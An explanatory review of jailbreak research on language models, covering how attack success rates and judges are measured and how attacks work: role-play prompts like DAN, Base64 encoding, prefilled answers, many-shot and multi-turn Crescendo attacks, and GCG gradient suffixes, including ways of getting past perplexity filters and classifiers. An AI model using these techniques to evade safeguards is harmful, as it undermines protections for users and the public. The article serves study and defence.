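# How jailbreak attacks on language models have grown more sophisticated: optimisation, adaptive and multi-modal attacks

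## What is a jailbreak, and how is its success measured?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do something its developer's safeguards are meant to prevent, such as explaining how to build a weapon. The term comes from mobile phones, whose owners "jailbroke" them to run software that the manufacturer had blocked. People began using it for language models soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when users started sharing hand-written prompts that got the model to ignore its rules, often by asking it to play a character who had none. Researchers have since written programs that search for such inputs, used other language models to write them, and extended the attacks to images and sound. Much of this work is red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses.

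### How a chat model comes to refuse

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text by continuing passages from the web, books and computer code. Nothing in that stage teaches it to withhold anything, so it handles a request for a dangerous recipe like any other passage. To turn the model into a chat assistant, the developer trains it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its answers by people or other models. Some of those conversations contain harmful requests, and training on them, known as safety training, makes the model more likely to refuse. This tendency is stored in the same numerical weights as everything else the model has learned, not in a list of forbidden topics that the software looks up.

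Developers of the larger commercial systems add further layers of protection. Many put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. Some run safety classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block what they classify as harmful. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests of leading models by this government body, also lists efforts to detect and ban malicious users, and bounty programmes that pay outsiders to report working attacks so that the company can fix them. "Safeguards" refers to all of these layers.

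Many experiments test only the safety-training layer, so an attack that succeeds there may still be blocked by a classifier on a commercial product. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without classifiers, and the Institute notes that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals too.

### Attackers, victims and access

Jailbreaks and prompt injections can look alike, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the intentions of the model's developer, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party works against the user by hiding instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. For example, an e-mail that a user asks an assistant to summarise might contain a line telling the assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger.

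The same search methods can produce both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and Nasr and colleagues used them on defences against both, so evidence about one often bears on the other. Success is easier to measure for many injections because a program can check the result, such as whether an e-mail was sent. With a jailbreak, somebody has to read the answer and decide whether it gave what the request asked for.

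What an attacker can do also depends on how much of the target model (the model under attack) is open to view. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

- White-box attackers have the whole model. They can read its weights and internal states, and they can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output.
- Black-box attackers with output scores can only send inputs, but for each one they receive the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words or word fragments. They can tell that a change has made a refusal slightly less likely even while the model goes on refusing.
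- Black-box attackers with text only see the finished answer. An ordinary user of a chat application is in this position.

An attacker without access to a model's internals may still be able to jailbreak it through transfer, where an attack developed on one model also works on another. The attacker can use full white-box access to an open-weight model to develop an input, then send it to a closed model, which requires only a text box.

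### Counting successes

The standard measure of jailbreak success is the attack success rate (ASR), a term used for at least two quantities. ASR per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. ASR per request with *k* attempts is the fraction of harmful requests for which at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds.

Attack success rate (ASR) can differ widely depending on whether it is counted per attempt or per request. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests 10 times, and 80 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread across 40 of the requests. ASR is then 8% per attempt and 40% per request. The tester can't conclude from either number that they have found a universal jailbreak, meaning one reusable attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The 80 successes might have come from dozens of different prompts that each worked on only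 one or two requests. Even a single prompt used throughout would have failed all 10 times on 60 of the 100 requests.

The gap between the two rates follows from probability. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 8% and ten tries, this is about 57%. The tester broke only 40 requests, which suggests that the chance of success varied widely between requests.

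*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how this arithmetic affects published results. It uses the example of an earlier paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported an ASR of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG, a gradient-based attack. Their method varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, drew 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising one, while GCG got one answer per request. A request that succeeds one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two percentages do not show which method is better.

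Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether simply repeating a request could work as an attack. They sent 160 unaltered requests from a published test set to a small open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high level of randomness, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best purpose-built jailbreak in the study that supplied the requests had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a new attack whose reported result is the best of many tries has to beat simple repetition to show much improvement.

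That 83% ASR is also weak evidence about safety, because many of the requests were not very harmful. The model had answered 31% of the requests when first asked, without any attack. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in the political activities category and found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed.

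Claims of a universal jailbreak also need to state how many requests the attack must work on and how good the answers must be. When the UK AI Security Institute times its experts, it looks for an attack that extracts forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a test of its safety classifiers, Anthropic gave red-teamers ten fixed questions and asked for one attack that drew out detailed answers across the set. Its strictest comparison was with a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse. By that standard, the most successful participant got answers to at most six of the ten questions, counting every report that person submitted. This falls short of a universal jailbreak, but a paper could have reported it as an ASR per request of up to 60% for that participant.

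### Judges and their errors

All these rates depend on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Expert readers are slow and expensive, and a large study can produce many thousands of answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) traces how researchers automated the judging. Early studies counted an answer as a success unless it opened with a stock refusal phrase. Others used classifiers built to detect toxic language, but toxicity differs from compliance, since useful instructions for a crime can be polite. Later studies asked a language model to judge, and the more careful ones gave it a scoring rubric or split the request into parts for it to mark separately.

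*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives two examples of replies wrongly counted as successful jailbreaks. Asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent, a model replied with a warning to keep detergent away from them. The phrase-matching test recorded a jailbreak because the warning contained no stock refusal phrase. In the other example, a language-model judge recorded a success when a model was asked about mining cryptocurrency on hijacked devices and instead explained how to investigate a compromised wallet.

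Judges can also err in the other direction. Davis and colleagues put the same yes-or-no question to three small language models and compared their verdicts with human labels. One, from Google's Gemma family, counted 38% of plain refusals as successful jailbreaks. Another, from Alibaba's Qwen family, made that mistake only 3% of the time but missed 74% of the answers that substantially fulfilled a harmful request. An attack called I-GCG had an ASR of 6% with Qwen as judge and 88% with Gemma. The judge also guided the attack, so each figure comes from a separate run and the gap is not due to scoring error alone. Davis and colleagues did not test large models as judges.

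Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect into a formula. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. For one attempt per request, the expected result is

reported ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their illustration, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the reported success rates average 60% for one system and 46% for the other, so two equally safe systems appear 14 points apart. This happens if the judge recognises 90% of successes on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, but recognises 76% of successes on the second and wrongly counts 16% of failures.

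False alarms distort the ASR most when real successes are rare, as they are with well-defended models. If the true rate is 1% and a judge with the same 90% recognition wrongly flags 5% of failures, the reported ASR is about 6%, and about five out of six reported successes are false. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in a thousand and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one refusal in a thousand tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human checks of flagged answers from several attacks, including Best-of-N, which sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request. In the paper's illustrated comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

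Studies appear to conflict on how reliable automated judges are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they did little better than chance. Mu compared six judging methods with human labels on two smaller sets, and the best agreed with people 92% and 95% of the time. Both studies tested the classifier distributed with a test set called HarmBench. It scored 88% on one of Mu's sets, but in *A Coin Flip for Safety* it scored 45% on one model's answers to unmodified requests and 58% on another's.

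Much of the difference probably comes from which answers people labelled. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and balanced real successes against false alarms before computing accuracy. A judge that made the same mistakes as the first and flagged everything would score exactly 50% on such a set. The result is good evidence that judges fail together on the hard cases and that using several of them does not help much, but it does not mean that they get half of all answers wrong. Mu's figures are also limited, because the answers come from older models and the study that introduced the winning method also built one of the two test sets. Even in those figures, the simplest language-model judge was wrong about more than a third of the answers it flagged in the harder set.

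Nasr and colleagues also warn that, because automated judges are machine-learning models, an attack guided by a judge's score may learn to fool the judge without getting past the target's safeguards. They saw something similar in one experiment while breaking twelve published defences. The attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. This single example involved a numerical score rather than a judge model, and they did not measure how often such things happen. They did check all their reported attacks by hand. A judge's approval also doesn't show whether the answer would help anyone do harm.

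### What "more sophisticated" can mean

Calling one jailbreak more sophisticated than another can mean any of four things. It may need less access, such as only a text box rather than the model's weights. It may need less human labour because a program or another language model does the work. It may make better use of feedback, choosing each new attempt based on the results of earlier ones. Or it may succeed against stronger defences, such as several layers of safeguards rather than safety training alone.

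An attack can be more sophisticated in one of these senses and less so in another. Gradient-based search gets very detailed feedback from the target model but needs complete access to it. An expert who spends days on one commercial system may get past defences that stop every automated method, though this takes far more work than the first hand-written prompts did. Sending the same request fifty times needs only a text box and almost no work, but no attempt makes use of the results of earlier ones.

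## Why can safety training be bypassed at all?

The best-known early hand-written jailbreak was DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), which gave ChatGPT detailed instructions for playing a character of that name. Users ranked such prompts on the website Jailbreak Chat. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried four of the site's top-ranked prompts and their own attacks on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. With one role-play prompt, AIM, GPT-4 answered 24 of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 answered none.

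Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused even a harmless request when it used the same role-play prompt. But other styles of prompt still worked, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks in the study succeeded against Claude.

### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. Wei and colleagues call this "competing objectives". One of their prompts told the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training rewards a model for following harmless instructions about wording, like this one. After the phrase, a refusal is an unlikely continuation, because people seldom agree enthusiastically and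 then decline in the next sentence.

To check whether the phrase itself mattered, they replaced it with a plain greeting. GPT-4 answered 7 of the 32 requests with the agreeing phrase and 2 with the greeting. Another prompt, which forbade common refusal words, got 8 answers, while a version that reversed the rules to encourage apologies got none. The numbers are small, but the prompts in each pair differ only in the part that should matter according to the theory.

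Their other explanation is "mismatched generalisation". A model learns from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand requests in a form it was never trained to refuse. In an attack by Wei and colleagues that used Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests and Claude answered 38%. The smaller, less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was harder to jailbreak this way. It answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the input.

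Combining several of these tricks worked far better than using any one alone. The strongest combination got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the 32 requests and Claude to answer 81%. It did about as well on 317 further requests that Wei and colleagues had not looked at while designing their attacks.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix the problem, because scale leaves the conflict between goals in place and adds abilities that safety training may not cover. They also argued that a safety classifier must be about as capable as the model it protects, since a filter that can't read Base64 can't block a request written in it. Their argument about scale is a good reason not to rely on it alone, but it leaves open whether developers can widen safety training as fast as abilities grow. They had no access to the training of the closed models they tested and presented both failure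 modes as hypotheses. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described them as a prominent hypothesis and stated that the reasons for such failures were insufficiently understood.

### Safety training that affects only the first few words

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, choosing each one based on the request and everything written so far. With open-weight models, researchers can compare a model before and after safety training to see which tokens of an answer the training changes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using small models from Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma families.

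They took 330 harmful requests and wrote out a harmful answer to each. At every position in these answers, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens with those of the original model. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P_trained(*v*) × log[P_trained(*v*) / P_original(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. The value is zero where the two models make identical predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Further into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted the next word much as the untrained one did.

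Suppose a harmful answer needs a compliant opening, and safety training has reduced the probability of that opening to 0.1%. Once the opening is there, the harmful continuation still has a probability of 90%. The chance of the whole answer is 0.001 × 0.9, or about 0.09%, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. An attacker who can supply the opening raises the chance to 90%.

Qi and colleagues wrote the first tokens of a harmful answer themselves and let the model continue. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this, and some commercial interfaces also allowed it. Llama 2 7B Chat almost always refused harmful requests when asked directly, but it produced harmful content for 42% of them after five such tokens and for 57% after forty. The original Llama 2 model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers started its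 answers with an apology and the beginning of a refusal.

They trace the pattern to how developers train models. People who write sample answers have no reason to start a harmful answer and then break off. In later training, the model learns from ratings of its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. The finding also helps explain why repeating a request can work, as it did for Chouldechova and colleagues. With enough random draws, one answer is likely to open without the usual refusal and continue from there. Many gradient-based attacks rely on the same weakness by searching for an input that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing.

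If shallow training causes these failures, deeper training should reduce them. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off partway and turns into a refusal. The success rate of attacks that supply the opening of the model's answer fell to between 3% and 5%. On the same requests, the success rate fell from 55% to 11% for attacks that varied the randomness settings, and from 37% to 18% for the gradient-based attack GCG. The model lost little quality on ordinary tasks. Shallow training therefore accounts for much of this model's weakness, though deeper training did not eliminate it.

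These were small models from 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow safety training as a known property of current models, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this, so it adds little evidence about newer ones. Its proposed defence trains the model to assess the conversation in writing and decide whether to answer before it starts answering. The largest differences from the untrained model then appear around that decision, and supplying a few words of agreement should no longer be enough to make the model answer.

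### Many examples in a single prompt

An attacker can also change what comes before the answer. In early 2023, a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a long essay. Within about a year, some could take in a million or more. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled this space with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then put the real request at the end. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with 5 exchanges and worked consistently with 256.

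Examples in a prompt can bypass safety training through in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from those examples without any change to its weights. The same ability lets a model format an invoice after seeing a few in the right format. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) describe in-context learning as approximately Bayesian in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. On this account, training gives the model a strong initial expectation about the kind of text it is continuing, and each example is evidence that shifts the expectation. Safety training lowers the starting probability of an assistant that complies with harmful requests, and enough examples of compliance raise it again.

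Anil and colleagues found that the attack strengthens along a predictable curve. For *n* examples,

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*.

The left side is the average "surprise" of the harmful answer, so lower values mean a more effective attack. *C* sets the starting difficulty, α sets how fast the model learns from examples, and *K* is a floor that the curve approaches. With invented values of *C* = 8, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, the probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.03% with one example to 14% with 16 and 61% with 256.

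Ordinary safety training raised the starting difficulty, *C*, but did not reduce α. In the invented case, doubling *C* to 16 would raise the number of examples needed to reach the 61% point from 256 to 1,024, so the attack would take longer prompts but still work. Anil and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models specifically to refuse prompts of this kind. Harmless tasks followed similar curves, so a defence that removed the model's ability to learn from examples might also make it less useful. Larger models tended to learn faster from examples, so fewer were needed to jailbreak them.

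The attacker doesn't need example exchanges on the forbidden subject. Examples from a wide range of other harmful topics worked about as well, while examples from one unrelated topic failed. The method needs an interface that lets the user send a fabricated conversation, which ordinary chat applications did not offer.

Screening the prompt before it reached the model worked better than retraining. Anthropic's summary of its research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that one screening technique cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of curve in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so the underlying behaviour persisted in at least one later model.

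The security company Adversa AI tested newer systems with a related attack that also exploits in-context learning. *Cross Model Vulnerability to Involuntary In Context Learning Attacks IICL* (2026) reports results for ten variants of the attack on 100 combinations of model and reasoning setting. No variant ever worked on 36 of these combinations, while at least one variant worked every time on a similar number. Nearly every Claude release resisted all the variants, and all models from the French company Mistral failed. The attack differs from many-shot jailbreaking, and Adversa has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Still, the wide split suggests that resistance now depends heavily on the developer, and that in-context learning does not make every model equally vulnerable.

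### Harmless questions that build on each other

Many-shot prompts are long and full of harmful text that a filter can detect. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack that avoids this problem. It starts with an innocent question about a subject and moves towards the forbidden request over several turns, each time asking the model to build on what it has just written. If the model refuses, the attacker withdraws the question and rephrases it. Working by hand, with at most four attempts per task, the researchers succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of system and task, though an output filter blocked the model's output in two of those cases. An automated version got GPT-4 to answer 49 of 50 requests within ten runs each.

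To see why this worked, Russinovich and colleagues took apart a mild three-turn example on Llama 2 70B. The conversation asked for a short history of English swearing, then for the history of one swear word, then for a paragraph using "it". They estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" instead of "I", the usual start of a refusal:

| Conversation before the final request | Final request | Chance of compliance |
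|---|---|---|
| History of the word only | Write a paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| History of swearing, then of the word | Write a paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| History of swearing, then of the word | The same, but referring to the word directly | under 1% |

The earlier turns mattered a great deal, but so did leaving the sensitive term out of the user's message. The model had already used the term, so the user only had to refer back to it. A filter that checks each user message separately would find little to block.

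Defences built for single prompts did not work as well against multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo on a model with "circuit breakers", a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. In an earlier study of this defence, a range of unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time. The two figures come from different tests, and the automated judge was sometimes too generous or too strict, but the researchers also jailbroke the model by hand in five conversations that met their own criteria.

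Commercial models have since become much harder to break in this way, but they are not immune. In tests for *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco measured an ASR of 2.19% for single-turn attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 and 11.16% for multi-turn attacks. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the ASR rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. The multi-turn figures cover several strategies, not only Crescendo. A longer conversation gives an attacker more chances, which may account for part of the increase.

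### Does a bypass always exist?

Each of these weaknesses has at least a partial remedy, but Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), claims to have proved that developers can never fix them all. His paper, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST's June announcement, *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, quotes him as saying that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

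The argument rests on these premises:

- A finite set of rules defines which prompts are unacceptable, and software enforces them.
- Unacceptable prompts are unlimited in number, because adding harmless text to one produces another, longer one.
- The software, which Vassilev calls a checker, recognises a fact about a prompt only by verifying a proof of it.

Vassilev then adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The argument concerns the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true for infinitely many prompts. If the checker could verify it for one of them, a short program could go through all prompts and proofs in order until it found a verified case, then output that prompt. This program needs only a fixed amount of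 code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*. For large *n*, it is much shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt once *n* is large enough.

This establishes that no checker can prove every true statement about prompts, but the unprovable statement concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt, and Vassilev draws *x* from the prompts that the policy already blocks. His conclusion that some harmful prompt must get through does not follow from the proof, because a system that refuses everything has a single, finite rule that no prompt can get past.

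That example suggests a more defensible claim, which also requires the guardrail to let acceptable requests through. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a result of this kind for guardrails that check programs before an AI agent runs them. For the classes of dangerous program it considers, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. A developer can avoid one type of error by accepting more of the other. Applying this result to jailbreaks requires a further argument, because whether a written request is harmful is a matter of judgement, not a mathematical property of a program.

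Real systems also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite. A complete list of correct verdicts would then be a perfect filter, at least where people agree on the verdicts. Vassilev extends his theorem to this case, but his practical point is that there are too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all. This is true, though it shows that building such a list is impractical rather than impossible.

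Even if a bypass always exists, an attacker still has to find it. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but the file is protected because guessing the key would take too long. If one in a thousand of an attacker's possible prompts works, random guessing takes about a thousand tries on average. If one in 10³⁰ works, guessing will never succeed in practice. In their survey of such theorems, *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) concluded that deductive results like these rule out guarantees of 100% security, which is a much weaker claim than saying every system is easy to break.

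Vassilev notes that his proof does not show attackers how to construct an attack. He recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to the guardrails and preparation to limit the damage when one fails, so that new attacks require more resources than attackers have. Whether this is achievable depends on how efficiently attackers can search for prompts that work. Crescendo's users changed their questions in response to each refusal, and an attacker with good feedback may find a rare prompt in far fewer tries than random guessing would take.

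## How do gradient-based attacks turn jailbreaking into optimisation?

A person who rewords a refused request usually learns only whether the new wording worked. With white-box access, a program can measure how close each wording came to working and use that to choose the next one. The best-known such program is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short run of tokens that it keeps altering until the model is likely to comply.

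### A score for agreement

Optimisation needs a number to improve. The probability of one particular harmful answer would be a poor choice, because most requests have many possible answers and Zou and colleagues wanted a suffix that would work for many requests. They scored only the opening of the answer. For each request, they wrote a target phrase in which the model agrees and restates what it has been asked for. The number to minimise, called the loss, is

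*L*(suffix) = −log P(target phrase | request + suffix).

The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is the sum of −log *p* over those tokens. It would be zero if the model were certain to open with the phrase. With natural logarithms, the loss grows by about 2.3 each time the phrase's probability falls tenfold.

This objective exploits the fact that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness that Qi and colleagues later measured. Restating the request in the target phrase also matters. If the target were only a word of agreement, the search might find a suffix that makes the model agree but then ignore the request and tell a joke. The loss would be low even though the attacker didn't get the requested content.

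### Searching one word at a time

A program can make each pixel of an image slightly lighter or darker, and the gradient shows which small changes would help the attack. Text doesn't allow small changes, because there is nothing to type halfway between "cat" and "dog". Inside the model, however, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, which a program can adjust smoothly. Zou and colleagues found it fairly easy to attack a model this way, but the adjusted embeddings usually match no real token, so they can't be entered into public chat services, which accept only text.

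The attacker therefore has to choose from a fixed vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Even if the program changes only one token at a time, it has 640,000 possible swaps to consider at each step. GCG uses the gradient to decide which of them are worth testing. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, then

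estimated change in loss = *g* · (*e*_new − *e*_old),

where *e*_old and *e*_new are the embeddings of the current token and its possible replacement. Each step of the search works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and use it to estimate the effect of every swap at every position.
2. Shortlist the swaps with the largest estimated falls in loss.
3. Run the model on a random sample of the shortlist to find the true loss for each.
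4. Keep the suffix with the lowest true loss and start again.

Suppose a tester wants a model to begin its answer to "What is the capital of France?" with "Bonjour", which it currently does 0.1% of the time. If "Bonjour" is a single token, the loss is 6.9. The table gives invented results for three swaps at one position in the suffix.

| New token | Estimated loss | True loss | Chance of "Bonjour" |
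|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| cheese | 5.1 | 7.1 | 0.08% |
| greet | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1% |

The program keeps "greet", although it ranked last in the estimate, and goes on to the next step. Once the loss has fallen to 0.5, the model opens with "Bonjour" about 61% of the time.

The estimates go wrong because the formula treats a jump to a different word as a tiny step. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the formula also multiplies the direction of a change by its size, so a large jump in a partly wrong direction can outrank a smaller one in the right direction. Its method ranks candidates by direction first, and the paper reports more successes in fewer steps.

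GCG tolerates such errors because it uses the true loss to decide which shortlisted swap to keep. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing the computed gradient with a predicted one, which need not be exact. However, Zou and colleagues noted that testing candidates uses by far the largest share of GCG's computation, so computing the gradient faster would save little on its own at their original settings.

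Most of these ideas already existed. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, also used gradients to shortlist tokens, but it chose one position in advance and tested replacements only there, whereas GCG considers all positions at once. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues used both methods to try to make Vicuna 7B, a small open-weight model, output exact harmful sentences. With the same number of replacements tested per step, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the sentences and GCG for 88%.

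### Cost and reusable suffixes

According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens. That is a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, but far more than anyone could type by hand. The attacker can run the search on a private copy of an open-weight model, where no company can see the failed attempts. Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day, so requiring heavy computation offers limited protection on its own.

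An attacker can also optimise one suffix to work on many requests, which avoids computing a new one for each. Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 harmful requests and searched for a suffix that lowered the total. They began with a single request and added another each time the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. They then tried the suffix on 100 new requests and counted any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. The ASR was 98% on Vicuna 7B and 84% on Llama 2 7B Chat, which had more thorough safety training. When they instead optimised a separate suffix for each request, Llama 2 complied with only 56%.

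### Transfer to closed models

The 2023 results drew attention mainly because some suffixes also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. The researchers optimised three suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and joined the three to make a fourth. They then tested the suffixes on 388 harmful requests.

| Model | Request alone | Best of the three short suffixes | At least one of the four suffixes works |
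|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column allows several attempts per request, so it overstates how well any single suffix works. PaLM 2, a Google model, also had eight chances to answer each prompt, and one harmful answer counted as a success. Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly higher combined figures for the two OpenAI models.

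Zou and colleagues questioned how far the result would generalise. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, the model on which transfer worked best. In research on images, attacks usually transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. Longer searches could also make transfer worse. Success on other models rose during the first half of a run and then began to fall, a sign that the suffix was fitting the peculiarities of the models used in the search. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) replaces the single long run with many short searches and chooses which of their suffixes to develop further.

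Later measurements also suggest that transfer depends heavily on the target. *TASO* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) reprints results for GCG suffixes on the HarmBench test set. Transferred suffixes succeeded on more than 80% of requests to Mistral 7B but on at most 20% of requests to Llama 2 70B. This gap exaggerates the effect of the suffixes, because Mistral 7B complied with 51% of the requests without any attack, while Llama 2 70B complied with none. High transfer rates on weakly trained models are therefore poor evidence that an attack will transfer to well-defended ones.

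The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest. Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publication and expected their published examples to stop working. Their results showed that a suffix developed entirely on open models could sometimes get past a closed model's safety training, though it often failed, as with Claude 2, where the success rate was 2%.

### Gibberish and perplexity filters

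GCG places no value on readable text, so its suffixes usually look like scraps of code, punctuation and unrelated words. A language model can detect this by measuring perplexity, which is high when the text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)],

where the sum runs over all *N* tokens in the prompt. A perplexity of 400 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 400 equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores far lower. When Wang and colleagues added a filter that blocked prompts scoring above 400, GCG's ASR on Llama 2 7B fell to 0%.

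Their own attack, TASO, still succeeded on 88% of requests behind the same filter. TASO also uses a gibberish suffix, but puts it after a template, a longer passage of ordinary English that contains the request. The template probably hides the suffix by lowering the prompt's average perplexity. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 30 and is followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000. The whole prompt scores about 550, and the filter blocks it. With another 200 tokens of text at a perplexity of 30, the score falls to about 49. A filter can avoid this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately, though it may then wrongly block more prompts that contain code or unusual names.

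An attacker can also optimise for readability. *Claudini* (2026), which compares 33 attack methods, describes how an earlier attack, COLD-Attack, adds a term to the loss that rewards fluent text. This leaves fewer suitable suffixes to find, because each one must both jailbreak the model and read fluently.

The same approach works against some safety classifiers. Wang and colleagues added a term that rewarded suffixes for making a classifier label the prompt "safe". With three open-weight classifiers from Meta's Llama Guard family, TASO's ASR was 84–90% on two small target models. The attackers could compute gradients for both the classifier and the target, which an outsider cannot do with a company's private classifier.

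### When the model agrees but does not help

A low loss guarantees only that the model is likely to open its answer with the target phrase. Wang and colleagues found answers that began with "Sure" and then refused, and others that gave instructions for an unrelated task or offered vague advice under an educational heading. They call this "target string overfitting". If answers that open with a refusal hardly ever succeed, then approximately

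P(success) = P(agreeing opening) × P(harmful answer | agreeing opening).

GCG optimises the chance that the model opens its answer by agreeing, but not the chance that it then goes on to help. If a suffix raises the chance of an agreeing opening to 95%, but only 40% of those answers go on to help, the attack succeeds 38% of the time. Raising the chance of an agreeing opening to 100% would add only two percentage points.

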